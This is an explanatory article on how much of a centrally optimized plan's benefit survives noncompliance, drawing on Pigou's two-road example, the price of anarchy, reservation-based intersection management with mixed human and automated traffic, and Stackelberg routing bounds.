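# How well centrally optimized plans hold up when some participants do not follow them

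## Central plans and the people who do not follow them

A central plan is a set of instructions that one person or program works out to get the best result for a group as a whole. Dispatchers make such plans for delivery vans, emergency managers make them for evacuations, and software now makes them for drivers and for other software. The planner normally calculates the benefit on the assumption that everyone will follow the plan, but some people will not. How much of the benefit remains depends on the setting, and researchers have reached quite different answers.

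Road traffic is the oldest of these settings, and navigation apps have made central planning practical there. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment that Google Research ran through Google Maps in ten large American cities. The team picked roughly 100 regularly jammed stretches of road in each city. For six months it alternated between days with the ordinary routing algorithm and days with an altered one, which added a penalty to the jammed stretches to steer trips onto other roads. Fewer than 2% of observed trips got a different recommendation. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted stretches and by about 0.35% across all the roads that the change affected, including those that took in the diverted cars.

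Google asked very little of drivers, because the alternative routes it offered had similar travel times. News coverage made this sound like a bigger imposition, as in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), which quotes a report by the news site SFGate. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the study, told SFGate that the team deliberately kept the change small because a large improvement would tempt more people to drive, and the new traffic would cancel the gain.

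Drivers were also free to choose any route the app showed them, as Roepel (2026) points out in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*. The researchers left open what happens when people do not take the route they are given, and Arora and Kreidieh do not report how many drivers took it. The speed gains therefore already include the effect of any drivers who ignored the advice, but they don't show how many more could have ignored it before the scheme failed.

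The *planner* is the person or program that computes one joint plan and tells each participant what to do (here, Google's altered algorithm). The *compliance rate*, c, is the share of participants who follow the plan. Everyone else is a *defector*, whatever the reason, including a driver who never received the instruction. The *degradation curve* plots the plan's performance against the share of defectors, 1 − c. With no defectors, performance is what the planner predicted. As the share of defectors grows, the curve might slope down gently, stay flat for a long way, or drop steeply after the first few.

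### Pigou's two roads

The standard example of what a planner can gain comes from the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 described two roads between the same two towns. Left alone, he wrote, traffic would spread out until driving a cart was equally troublesome on both, yet moving "a few carts" from one road to the other might greatly help those who stayed while hardly hurting anyone else. McDonald (2013) traces the history of the example in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*. Pigou used the roads to argue that competitive industries with rising costs produce too much. The economist Frank Knight showed in 1924 that the example did not prove this, and Pigou dropped it from later editions of his book. Transport economists took it up again in the 1950s.

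Pigou's passage contains no numbers. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) sets out the modern version, in which one unit of traffic travels from the same start to the same destination. The unit stands for a very large crowd of drivers, each of whom makes a negligible difference. The long road takes 1 hour however many drivers use it. The short road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, so it is nearly instant when empty and takes an hour when everyone is on it.

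Without a plan, each driver can reason that the short road never takes more than an hour, and takes less if even a few others go the long way. So everybody takes the short road, it fills up, and everybody needs an hour. This is the *user equilibrium*, the outcome in which no participant gains by switching. The traffic researcher John Wardrop stated the principle in 1952. In a road network, it means that no route in use takes longer than any other route between the same two points.

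Now let a planner choose the share x. The drivers on the short road spend x hours each and the remaining 1 − x spend one hour each, so the average is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x².

This is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4 of an hour.

| Share on the short road | Time on the short road | Time on the long road | Average time | Saving for one driver who switches from long to short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
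| none | 0 min | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| 1/4 | 15 min | 60 min | 48.75 min | 45 min |
| 1/2 | 30 min | 60 min | 45 min | 30 min |
| 3/4 | 45 min | 60 min | 48.75 min | 15 min |
| all | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min | 0 min |

The half-and-half split is the *system optimum*, the assignment that minimizes total cost, here total travel time. With a fixed number of drivers, it also minimizes average travel time. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) introduces the idea with a benevolent dictator who chooses everyone's route, which it admits is a bit fanciful. Real counterparts include a logistics dispatcher who assigns routes to a fleet.

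In a road network, the *price of anarchy* is the total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the total travel time at the system optimum. In Pigou's network it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Roughgarden proves that it cannot exceed 4/3 in any network, however large, in which travel time on each road is a linear function of the traffic on it. On real roads, delay climbs more steeply as traffic builds up. Transport engineers often model delay with the fourth power of traffic, and for functions of that type the worst case rises to about 2.15.

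These are worst cases, and the gain in an actual city is likely to be smaller. Çolak, Lima and González, in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, modelled centralized routing that takes the social good into account to varying degrees, and found that a moderate degree already saves significant travel time overall. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that routing close to the social optimum cuts the time lost to congestion by up to 30%, or one to three minutes per driver. That saving would be noticeable across a city, but a single driver might not notice it and so has little reason to care whether the plan succeeds.

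### Why the optimum does not hold by itself

The last column of the table shows why the plan is hard to sustain. At the optimum, drivers on the long road spend an hour and those on the short road spend half an hour, so any driver on the long road can save 30 minutes by switching. The saving shrinks as more drivers switch, but it reaches zero only when everyone is back on the short road and the plan has been undone.

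This can happen without any driver being foolish or malicious. A driver who joins the short road considers only their own travel time, x hours, but also slows everyone already there by a tiny amount, and these delays add up to another x hours. The planner counts both and stops sending drivers to the short road when 2x reaches 1, but drivers choosing for themselves keep joining until x reaches 1.

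The plan leaves no one worse off. Drivers sent the long way need an hour, the same as they would with no plan. But a driver at the fork sees that the other road is faster. Morandi (2021), in *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment*, a survey of attempts to find a compromise between the equilibrium and the optimum, calls the optimum "unstable" because it treats drivers with the same start and destination unequally, and drivers who notice may stop complying. Ordinary navigation apps do not help much, because they send each user along whichever route is quickest at the moment. Morandi concludes that the resulting traffic is probably closer to the inefficient equilibrium than to the optimum.

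### Who the defectors are

The driver at Pigou's fork is a *selfish* defector, one who pursues their own interest. *Faulty* defectors make mistakes or ignore instructions, and *hostile* defectors want to do harm.

A traffic dispute in Fremont, California, involved both faulty and selfish defectors. According to KALW (2017), a Bay Area radio station, navigation apps kept sending drivers down a route restricted by a street sign because the apps' data did not include the sign. A driver who trusts the app and never notices the sign is a faulty defector from the city's traffic plan. Drivers who see the sign but "take their chance", as one interviewee put it, because no police officer is there to enforce it are selfish defectors. Both kinds of driver behave the same way on the road, but correcting the apps' data would stop only the faulty ones.

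A single hostile defector could falsely report a crash on Pigou's short road without driving anywhere. A planner who believed the report would send everyone the long way, and the average travel time would go back to 60 minutes.

Whether a participant is selfish, faulty or hostile affects what a planner can predict. In *Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents*, Sharon, Albert and colleagues (2017) study a network manager who can direct only the "compliant" drivers, while the others take whatever route is fastest for them. Because the others consistently choose this way, the manager can work out how they will respond to any assignment and choose one accordingly. The manager can't predict a faulty driver's response this way, except perhaps on average. A hostile driver may look for a response that the manager did not plan for.

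### Part of the gain, all of it, or more

In Pigou's network, the plan cuts the average trip from 60 minutes to 45. If defectors push the average up to 50 minutes, the plan loses a third of its gain but is still worth having. Drivers' route choices alone can at worst erase the gain, because no way of dividing the drivers between the two roads gives an average above 60 minutes.

That floor is a peculiarity of the example. Suppose the short road is twice as sensitive to traffic, so that it takes 2x hours instead of x. Without a plan, half the drivers end up on each road and everyone needs an hour. The optimum now puts only a quarter of them on the short road, where they need 30 minutes, and brings the average down to 52.5. Then some of the drivers whom the planner sent the long way turn off onto the short road:

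- If they make up an eighth of all drivers, the average is about 54.4 minutes, and a quarter of the gain has gone.
- If they make up a quarter, both roads take an hour and the gain is zero.
- If they make up half, the short road takes 90 minutes and the average is 82.5, far worse than if nobody had planned anything.

Well-informed selfish drivers would never reach the last case, because the short road stops being attractive once half of all drivers are on it, but drivers who act on old information could. If everyone on the long road sees the same 30-minute estimate for the short one and switches at the same moment, each choice looks sensible, but together they put more than half of all drivers on the short road.

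A planner loses little by trying a plan if the participants who ignore it can at most cancel its gains. But if they can make results worse than they were before the plan, then before giving the first instruction the planner needs a decent estimate of the compliance rate and measurements of how results worsen as compliance falls.

### Where researchers disagree

Researchers disagree about how much noncompliance a centrally optimized plan can tolerate and what to do about it. Some hold that a few defectors can undo a plan, and others that a plan can absorb a great many. A third view is that controlling a minority of participants is enough. A fourth is that the plan must be worth following for each participant, and a fifth is that the planner should be trained from the start among people it does not control. Much of the disagreement stems from differing circumstances, namely whether the outcome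 depends on every participant, whether the planner can see deviations and re-plan, whether people deviate independently or together, and whether the defectors are selfish, faulty or hostile. A planner trained to withstand hostile participants may also do less well among cooperative ones.

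## The case that a few defectors can undo a plan: reserved crossings at intersections

On the most pessimistic view, the more efficient a plan is, the less slack it leaves for anyone who ignores it. The best evidence for this comes from simulated road junctions. A driver who switches from Pigou's long road to the short one slows everyone there a little, but when a planner times crossing cars to narrowly miss each other, each car depends on the others being where the plan put them.

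### Booking a path through a junction

A traffic light stops whole streams of cars, including many that could have crossed safely. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, proposed that self-driving cars should book their way through instead. In their system, Autonomous Intersection Management (AIM), a program called the intersection manager runs the junction and acts as the planner. Each car has its own driving program, which books a path much as a guest books a hotel room:

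1. The approaching car sends a request with its arrival time, its speed, its size, how hard it can accelerate and brake, and which way it wants to go.
2. The manager, which divides the junction into a grid of small tiles, simulates the car's trip and lists the tiles the car would cover at each moment, plus a safety margin.
3. The manager checks the list against earlier bookings. It first tries a trip at full acceleration and then one at constant speed, and if both need a tile that another car has booked for the same moment, it rejects the request.
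4. If there is no conflict, the manager books the tiles and sends a confirmation, which includes the acceleration the car must keep to.
5. A rejected car slows down and asks again. No car may enter without a confirmation.

A lost message only causes delay, because a car that receives no message must act as if it has no booking. The manager serves requests as they arrive and doesn't search for the best order of crossing.

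Even so, AIM caused little delay in simulation. Dresner and Stone modeled a crossing with three lanes from each direction and measured delay as the extra travel time that the junction causes. Average delay under AIM reached about 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic, nearly matching an impossible junction in which cars could pass through one another. They estimated that AIM cut delay roughly a hundredfold compared with traffic lights, but those lights ran on fixed timers, and many real ones now adjust to traffic.

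### What human drivers do to the gain

All of this assumes every car is automated. A human driver can't send a request or keep to a path timed in fractions of a second, so human drivers count as defectors however well they drive. The compliance rate c is the share of automated cars.

In *Sharing the Road*, Dresner and Stone (2007) kept ordinary traffic lights for human drivers and let automated cars cross on red if they could get a reservation. The intersection manager had no sensors to show where the human drivers were or which way they would turn, so for safety it assumed a human-driven car "anywhere one could be". It treated every path with a green light as occupied, even on an empty road, and rejected any request that crossed one.

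Ordinary lights give a green to all lanes from one direction at once. Those green paths cover so much of the junction that an automated car facing a red light can only turn right. Dresner and Stone also tried giving the green to one lane at a time, which frees more of the junction for bookings but makes a human driver wait while every other lane takes its turn.

The runs with 50% and 10% human drivers used the ordinary lights, and those with 5% and 1% used the one-lane lights. Average delay fell each time the share of human drivers fell, and the paper presented this as a smooth path towards full automation. But the big drop came only with the one-lane lights, which made human drivers wait longer. When they made up 5% of drivers, their delay in light traffic was longer than it would have been at an ordinary traffic light.

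Sharon and Stone (2017), in *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections*, judged the same results much less favorably. They wrote that AIM was no better than traffic signals once more than 10% of cars had human drivers, apart from a mild improvement that came from automated cars turning right on red, which human drivers in the United States may do anyway. They also cited a forecast that automated cars would not reach 90% of traffic before 2045, so AIM would have been of little use for decades.

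The 10% figure is imprecise. It is where Dresner and Stone changed the lights, and it falls between two of the few mixtures they tried. They did not test the range in between. But it is clear enough that a system that nearly eliminated delay among automated cars did almost nothing when one car in ten had a human driver.

### One car that stops

The human drivers in these simulations obeyed the lights, so they only delayed the others. A car that breaks down in the middle of the junction defects through a fault and can do far more damage. Inside the junction, automated cars disregard their own sensor readings of other cars, because a planned near miss looks just like an imminent collision.

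Dresner and Stone tested this by stopping one car at a random place in the junction and watching for 60 seconds. When the manager kept granting bookings regardless, an average of 28 cars crashed at a junction with three lanes from each direction, and 91 at a junction with six.

Two simple measures prevented nearly all of this. When the manager stopped granting bookings as soon as the first car crashed, the averages fell to 2.6 and 3.2 cars. When it also sent an emergency message that reached every car, they fell to 1.4 and 1.8, counting the car that Dresner and Stone had stopped. The manager has to detect the crash quickly, because each second of delay did about as much harm as the message failing to reach a fifth of the cars.

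### When a plan needs everyone

The pessimistic view also rests on a piece of general arithmetic. Suppose that a plan works only if all n participants follow it, and that each follows it with probability c, independently of the others. The plan then works with probability cⁿ. With 100 participants who are each 99% reliable, that is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A plan that almost everyone follows almost all the time therefore fails in nearly two cases out of three. With ten participants it would work 90% of the time. With a hundred, each would have to be about 99.9% reliable to reach the same success rate. Game theorists study the same structure in the Stag Hunt, where hunters catch the stag only if all of them hold their posts.

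The formula assumes that participants fail independently and that the plan needs all of them. If they instead all fail on the same occasions, say on the one day in a hundred when the radio is down, the plan works 99% of the time whatever the size of the group. And many plans don't need everyone, as in Pigou's road example.

In their crash tests, Dresner and Stone sent five cars a second through the three-lane junction. In Sharon and Stone's simulations, cars could contact the manager from 200 meters away, or eight seconds at the speed limit. Combining these figures puts roughly 40 cars within range at any moment. If the manager could work only when all 40 were automated, then by the formula it could work 67% of the time with 1% of drivers human, and 1.5% of the time with 10% human.

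But a human driver blocks only the paths that lead out of their own lane. If 40 cars are spread over twelve lanes, each lane has three or four, and with 10% human drivers about 70% of the lanes would have none. A manager that could identify those lanes would need only three or four cars to comply at a time, instead of all 40.

### Finding the lanes with human drivers

Sharon and Stone built a manager that can tell. Their protocol, Hybrid AIM, adds one piece of equipment, a sensor that counts the cars approaching in each lane. A camera, a radar or a wire loop in the road surface will do. The manager then compares two numbers for each lane:

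- v, the number of cars that the sensor detects;
- r, the number of different cars in that lane that have asked for a booking.

If v is greater than r, as when a lane has three cars but only two requests, at least one car has not sent a request, and the manager assumes that a human is driving it. The rule errs on the safe side, since human drivers never send requests and so can't be mistaken for automated cars. The manager treats an automated car as human-driven if its request is lost, which causes some delay but endangers nobody.

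The hybrid manager keeps a green path clear only if a human driver is on it or in the lane leading to it. If northbound traffic has the green and nobody is coming, the original manager would refuse an automated car from the east for the whole green, while the hybrid one would let it cross. The hybrid manager approves every request that the original would have approved, and some more.

For this to work, human drivers must also stay in their lanes close to the junction, and the manager can grant bookings no more than 3.5 seconds ahead, so that the sensors have time to register every approaching car.

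Sharon and Stone simulated a four-way junction with three lanes on each approach and a three-way junction with two lanes on each. They set the share of automated cars at 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, and ran each setting for 20 simulated hours. Even at 1%, the automated cars had shorter delays than they would have had at ordinary traffic lights.

At that level the protocol mainly benefits the owners of automated cars. At the three-way junction, human drivers did about as well as before. Traffic as a whole hardly moved faster. In fairly heavy traffic at the four-way junction, the number of cars getting through per hour rose from 4,989 with ordinary lights to 5,013 with 1% automated cars, 5,065 with 10% and 5,367 with 50%. Sharon and Stone concluded that congestion does not improve until more than 10% of cars are automated.

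They wanted automated cars to have a bigger advantage so that more people would buy them, and they recommended strict turning rules for human drivers and loose ones for automated cars. If a human driver in the right-hand lane may go straight or turn right, the manager has to keep both paths clear. Limiting that driver to right turns lets others book the path straight ahead. Human drivers were again worse off, because they waited longer under this arrangement in medium and heavy traffic.

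### The hybrid at real junctions

Parks-Young and Sharon (2022), in *Intersection Management Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles*, tested the hybrid under more realistic conditions. They modelled three junctions in Utah with their actual lanes, speed limits and recorded traffic. They compared the hybrid with modern signals, which lengthen a green light when more cars arrive and adjust their timing to recent traffic.

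The 2017 version did badly because it needs lights that run on a fixed timer, which are much worse than modern signals. The fixed timer lets the manager work out in advance which paths will be green. Figures in the companion *Technical Report* (2022), by the same two researchers, show that the hybrid matched modern signals only when between 50% and 70% of cars were automated.

Parks-Young and Sharon therefore extended it. When a human driver approaches, the new manager calculates the earliest and latest times each light could be green and keeps the driver's path clear of conflicting bookings for that whole interval. This lets it work alongside modern signals. The combination never did worse than the signals alone, and it cut delay significantly once more than 15% of cars were automated.

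They also overturned the advice on turning rules by showing that giving automated cars looser rules than human drivers often made delays longer. One cause is that an automated car waiting to turn left from a middle lane can't get a booking while human drivers keep coming the other way, so it holds up everyone behind it.

The other cause is deadlock. Two automated cars face each other, each waiting to turn left from a lane in which human drivers may only go straight, and each has a human driver stuck behind it. The sensors detect a human driver in each lane but not that the driver is second in line. The manager therefore keeps both paths straight ahead clear. Each left turn would cross one of those paths, so neither car can move until the lights change. At one junction with fixed timers and 20% automated cars, the average delay was about 109 seconds when automated cars had looser turning rules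 than human drivers, and 56 seconds when everyone had the same rules. Both figures are underestimates because queues overflowed the simulator. Parks-Young and Sharon recommend the same turning rules for everyone.

Their report also gives a full degradation curve. The table shows average delay at the one junction where queues never overflowed, with the extended hybrid and modern signals. The last column compares each delay with the 30 seconds under signals alone.

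| Share of human drivers | Average delay | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 s | all |
| 10% | 9.2 s | 71% |
| 20% | 14.0 s | 55% |
| 50% | 21.8 s | 28% |
| 90% | 28.4 s | 5% |
| 99% | 29.8 s | 1% |
| 100% | 30.0 s | none |

The first human drivers add the most delay. The first 10% add 8.3 seconds to the average, and the next 10% add 4.8. A few defectors make delay ten times as long as at a fully automated junction, but most of the gain over traffic lights, which a city would otherwise have, remains. The other two junctions kept about four fifths of that gain with 10% human drivers, although queues overflowed in some of those runs.

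The original system collapsed almost completely because its design assumed that a human driver might be on any path with a green light. Human drivers obeyed the lights in both systems, but in the second the manager could find out which lanes they were in. The remaining loss is harder to remove because automated cars share lanes with human drivers and get stuck behind them at red lights.

### Newer planners for mixed traffic

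*LIDSA* (2026) describes the original system's first-come-first-served rule as the basis for many extensions. Mertens and Buchholz (2025) write in *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* that most of this research assumes every car is automated. They say earlier schemes using traffic lights to accommodate human drivers work well only when those drivers make up at most 10% of traffic.

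Their own planner uses no traffic lights. Roadside sensors track every car, and five times a second the planner simulates the next 12 seconds with the cars crossing in various orders. It predicts what human drivers will do with a model trained on recorded traffic. It then tells pairs of automated cars which should go first, while human drivers follow the ordinary right-of-way rules. The planner still cautiously assumes that each human driver will take whichever route conflicts most with the others, but only for human drivers who are actually present.

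Mertens and Buchholz simulated about 290 hours of traffic on 13 real road layouts, most of them roundabouts and small intersections, with at most ten cars at a time. With 40% automated cars, average waiting time fell by 13% and the number of cars getting through rose by 3%. When all cars were automated, waiting fell by 65% and throughput rose by 19%. About half of the 13% reduction came from telling automated cars which of the others would not cross their path.

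The slow start may occur because the planner can reorder a pair of cars only if both are automated. If a share c of cars are automated and cars mix at random, both cars are automated in a share c² of pairs. That is 16% of pairs when 40% of cars are automated, and 81% when 90% are. Other researchers train automated cars by trial and error to coordinate among human drivers, instead of writing the rules by hand.

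Physical tests are still small. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a trial with four automated model cars and one under human control. The human-driven car, the one defector, interrupted the plan only while it crossed. The system then went back to managing the automated cars by priority.

Some benefits of automated cars do not depend on a joint plan. A car that keeps a shorter gap saves road space whether or not the driver behind it cooperates. *MIXSim* (2026) models traffic in which automated cars follow the car ahead more closely than human drivers do. In one test, a congested junction took 20.4 minutes to clear after new cars stopped arriving when all the drivers were human, and no more than 3.6 minutes when at least half the cars were automated. The closer following is built into the model, so these figures can't show that real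 cars would manage it.

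## The case that a plan can absorb many defectors: assigning drivers to routes

At a junction where cars book their crossing, the plan depends on each car being where the planner expects it. A route plan can tolerate more defectors because travel times depend on how many drivers take each road, not on which drivers they are or exactly when they arrive, so one driver can take another's place. In some networks, the planner can still get exactly the planned traffic even when many drivers do not follow the plan.

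### Pigou's roads with defectors

In Pigou's example, the long road always takes an hour, and the short road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. The optimal plan sends half the drivers down each road, for an average of 45 minutes. Suppose a share s of the drivers is selfish, so the compliance rate c is 1 − s. The selfish drivers all take the short road because it is never slower.

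Suppose first that the planner does not react and goes on splitting the other drivers evenly. The short road then carries s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2 of the traffic, the long road carries (1 − s)/2, and the average time in hours is

((1 + s)/2)² + (1 − s)/2 = (3 + s²)/4.

With 10% selfish drivers, the average trip takes 45.15 minutes, which is nine seconds, or a third of one percent, longer than if everyone followed the plan. The plan saves an average of 15 minutes when everyone follows it. If a fraction s of drivers defect, the saving shrinks by a share s², which is 1% when a tenth of the drivers defect and 25% when half do.

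A planner who knows about the defectors can do better by sending fewer compliant drivers down the short road. As long as the defectors' share s is at most 0.5, the planner can keep half the traffic on that road, and the average travel time stays optimal. Above 0.5, the short road carries too many cars even if every compliant driver takes the long one, and the average travel time becomes s² + 1 − s. The table gives times in minutes.

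| Selfish drivers | Average, old split kept | Average, others reassigned | Selfish driver's time, others reassigned | Compliant drivers' average time, others reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0 | 45.0 | – | 45.0 |
| 10% | 45.2 | 45.0 | 30 | 46.7 |
| 25% | 45.9 | 45.0 | 30 | 50.0 |
| 50% | 48.8 | 45.0 | 30 | 60.0 |
| 75% | 53.4 | 48.8 | 45 | 60.0 |
| 90% | 57.2 | 54.6 | 54 | 60.0 |
| 100% | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60 | – |

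As the last two columns show, the planner absorbs more defectors by sending compliant drivers onto the slower road more often. When hardly anyone defects, a randomly assigned compliant driver averages 45 minutes and a defector needs 30. When half the drivers defect, every compliant driver needs an hour and defectors still need 30 minutes, so the advantage of defecting has doubled, although the average for the whole group has not changed. The calculation treats s as fixed, but in practice it might soon change.

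### Why small departures cost little

Because the plan is optimal, a few defectors barely raise the average time, even if the planner does nothing. If the share on the short road is 1/2 + d, the average time is 3/4 + d², which has no term in d alone. The first driver who moves to the short road saves 30 minutes but adds a total of 30 minutes to the other drivers' trips, so everyone's combined time does not change. The added delays noticeably outweigh the savings only after many drivers have moved.

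The same is true of any smooth cost near its minimum. A small deviation from the optimum adds very little to the cost, and a deviation twice as large adds about four times as much. Junction bookings don't have this tolerance for small deviations, because two cars either need the same tile at the same moment or they do not.

How much departure a plan can absorb depends on how sharply the curve of average travel time bends around its minimum. In the variant where the short road takes 2x hours, the average time is 7/8 + 2d² hours, so the same departure adds twice as much time, while the gain from the plan is only half as large. The curve bends more sharply still when roads are near capacity, where delay climbs steeply.

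Jalota, Solovey and colleagues, in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment*, measured something similar on models of real road networks. They moved away from the optimum to make routes fairer, defining unfairness as the largest ratio between the travel times of two drivers who make the same trip. (In Pigou's network it is 2 at the optimum.) They could halve unfairness while adding at most 2% to total travel time. But the gain from planning can itself be just a few percent, so a 2% increase may cancel much of it.

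### Planning around selfish drivers

In *Stackelberg routing*, a planner reassigns the compliant drivers to make up for the others. The planner assigns the vehicles under its control first, and the selfish drivers then respond until none gains by switching routes. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in the 1930s modelled markets in which one firm moves first and its rivals react. Swamy's *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games* describes the approach as appealingly simple, because the planner doesn't need to communicate with the selfish drivers or use money.

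In Pigou's network, half the drivers can be selfish at no cost because the optimum needs half the drivers on the quicker road anyway. Sharon and colleagues turned this observation into a method for any road network. It finds the largest amount of selfish traffic that the network can hold while total travel time stays at the optimum:

1. Compute the system optimum, which gives the traffic and the travel time on every road if everyone complied.
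2. For each starting point, mark the roads on routes that are the quickest at those travel times and also have the lowest marginal cost. A route's *marginal cost* is the driver's own time plus the delay that the driver causes to everyone else.
3. Put as much selfish traffic as possible on the marked roads, within some limits. There can be no more selfish trips between two places than there are trips in total, drivers who enter a junction must also leave it unless they have arrived, and no road may carry more than it does at the optimum.
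4. The trips that are left over are the ones that must comply.

Step 3 is a linear program, an optimization problem in which the goal and all the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers solve such problems quickly even for a large city. The marginal-cost test in step 2 matters because the optimum sends traffic only along routes with the lowest marginal cost, so a selfish driver on any other route departs from the optimum even if that route is quick. In one example that Sharon and colleagues constructed, leaving out the test would raise the apparent limit on selfish traffic from 1.63 units to 2.63, out of 4.63 in total.

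They ran the method on six standard models of American road networks.

| Network | Road links | Trips | Travel time saved if all comply | Smallest share that must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 76 | 360,600 | 3.8% | 13% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 258 | 65,576 | 3.0% | 20% |
| Anaheim | 914 | 104,694 | 1.8% | 20% |
| Chicago (simplified "sketch" network) | 2,950 | 1,260,907 | 2.3% | 27% |
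| Philadelphia | 40,003 | 18,503,872 | 3.4% | 50% |
| Chicago region | 39,018 | 1,360,427 | 5.1% | 53% |

In Sioux Falls, drivers on 87% of trips could choose their routes selfishly and the planner would still get the full benefit. Larger networks need more compliance. Sharon and colleagues suggest this is because the optimum uses more routes as a network grows, while the number of quickest routes grows more slowly.

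Defectors have little to undo here, because full compliance saves only 2% to 5% of travel time. In Anaheim it saves about 14 seconds on an average trip of 13.6 minutes, and in the Chicago region about 75 seconds on a trip of nearly 25 minutes. A city may well value that saving, but it is far smaller than the quarter of travel time that full compliance saves in Pigou's example.

The 13% of drivers who comply must also be on particular trips. The linear program allows selfish routing on trips where drivers would take a suitable route anyway. If volunteers signed up at random, some would be on trips where the planner has no use for them, while other trips would have too few compliant drivers. Reaching the exact optimum would then take a higher overall rate, set by whichever trip needs the largest share of compliant drivers. Sharon and colleagues had in mind a scheme that pays drivers to accept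 tolls, and they recommend working out which drivers are most worth recruiting.

Their assumption about selfish drivers, on the other hand, is probably too pessimistic. To allow for rounding errors, they counted a route as the quickest if it came within a set margin of the best time, at most about 25 millionths of a second in any network. Real drivers don't notice a difference of ten seconds, and a planner who could rely on that would need fewer compliant drivers.

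The traffic model is simple. Travel time on each road follows a standard formula in which, compared with an empty road, a trip takes 15% longer at capacity and 3.4 times as long at twice capacity. The formula is static, so traffic flows at a constant rate and no queue builds up and blocks the junction behind it. According to Morandi, the user equilibrium in such models assumes that drivers know all the available routes and that flows are stable over time. The model also treats the number of trips between each pair of places as known and fixed. On a real morning the planner would have to estimate it, and a crash or a concert would change it.

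The method works only if enough drivers comply. With fewer, the planner cannot reach the optimum, and finding the best achievable assignment is *NP-hard*, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. Roughgarden proved this hardness result even for parallel roads with linear delays. Planners therefore use simpler rules, and theorists have worked out how badly those rules can perform.

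### How bad it can get

One simple rule is to compute the optimum for all drivers, then assign the compliant ones to roads in the same proportions. With 80% compliance, the planner sends each road 80% of its optimal traffic, and the selfish drivers choose their own routes. The planner who kept the old half-and-half split in Pigou's network followed this rule.

Karakostas and Kolliopoulos, in *Stackelberg Strategies for Selfish Routing in General Multicommodity Networks*, and Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer (2010), in *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*, proved a limit on the damage when travel time on each road is a linear function of its traffic. Total travel time is at most

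(1 + √(1 − c))² / (2(1 + √(1 − c)) − 1)

times the optimum, whatever the network looks like. (Both papers write α for the compliance rate c.) With the selfish share s = 1 − c, the formula simplifies to 1 + s/(1 + 2√s). At c = 0 it gives 4/3, the familiar price of anarchy for linear delays. At c = 0.5 it gives 1.21, and at c = 0.9 it gives 1.06.

Pigou's network does much better than this. With the same rule, its total is 1 + s²/3 times the optimum, or 1.003 with 10% selfish drivers. A network that the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968 shows where the worse cases come from. Two routes lead from start to finish. Each has a narrow stretch, which takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, and a wide stretch, which always takes an hour. The two routes have these stretches in opposite order. If half the drivers take each route, everyone needs 90 minutes. If an instant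 shortcut is then added between the two midpoints, a driver can take both narrow stretches and avoid the wide ones. When all drivers are selfish, they all do this, and everyone needs two hours.

Bonifaci and colleagues proved that when a share s of drivers in Braess's network is selfish, no assignment of the others can bring total travel time below 1 + s²/3 times the optimum. So planners can't always fully offset defectors by reassigning everyone else, as they can in Pigou's network. The added time is still small when s is small. With 10% selfish drivers, the average trip takes 18 seconds longer than the optimum of 90 minutes.

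Bonifaci and colleagues extended Braess's idea to longer chains of narrow stretches, and at certain compliance rates these networks reach the limit exactly. The network for c = 0.75 has three routes, each with an hour of fixed driving time and one narrow bridge that takes x hours to cross. Shortcuts let a driver cross all three bridges in a row and skip the fixed stretches.

At the optimum, a third of the drivers take each route, and everyone needs 80 minutes. If a quarter of the drivers defect and cross all three bridges, each bridge carries half the traffic instead of a third. Everyone, including the defectors, then needs 90 minutes, the same as with no plan. A quarter of the drivers is enough to eliminate the whole gain because each defector adds traffic to three bridges instead of one.

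Real delays are not linear, and the guarantees weaken when delays rise more steeply with traffic. The table gives upper limits on total travel time as multiples of the optimum. The first two columns of multiples are for the rule that keeps the optimal proportions. The last two are for a rule Roughgarden analysed, which fills the slowest of the optimal routes first because selfish drivers won't take them voluntarily.

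| Compliance rate c | Any network, linear delays | Any network, fourth-power delays | Parallel roads, linear delays | Parallel roads, any delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 2.15 | 1.33 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.70 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.07 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.21 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

The fourth-power column applies to the formula that transport engineers use, and it comes from a bound that Bonifaci and colleagues proved for polynomials of any degree. With 90% compliance, the total could still be 21% above the optimum. That is far more than the entire gain from planning in any of the six American networks, so the bound is not useful for them. It does rule out very large losses, but only a calculation on the actual network can show whether a plan is worth having.

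Without a planner, total travel time on parallel roads can be any number of times the optimum. If the delay on Pigou's short road stays near zero until the road is almost full and then rises sharply, selfish drivers still all take it and need an hour each, while a planner could get the average close to zero. Roughgarden's result, in the last column, is that a planner who controls a share c of the traffic can keep the total to at most 1/c times the optimum, or twice the optimum with half the drivers.

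Swamy extended the result to *series-parallel* networks, which consist of roads joined end to end or side by side, with no Braess-style shortcuts. In these networks, the limit is 1 + 1/c for any delays.

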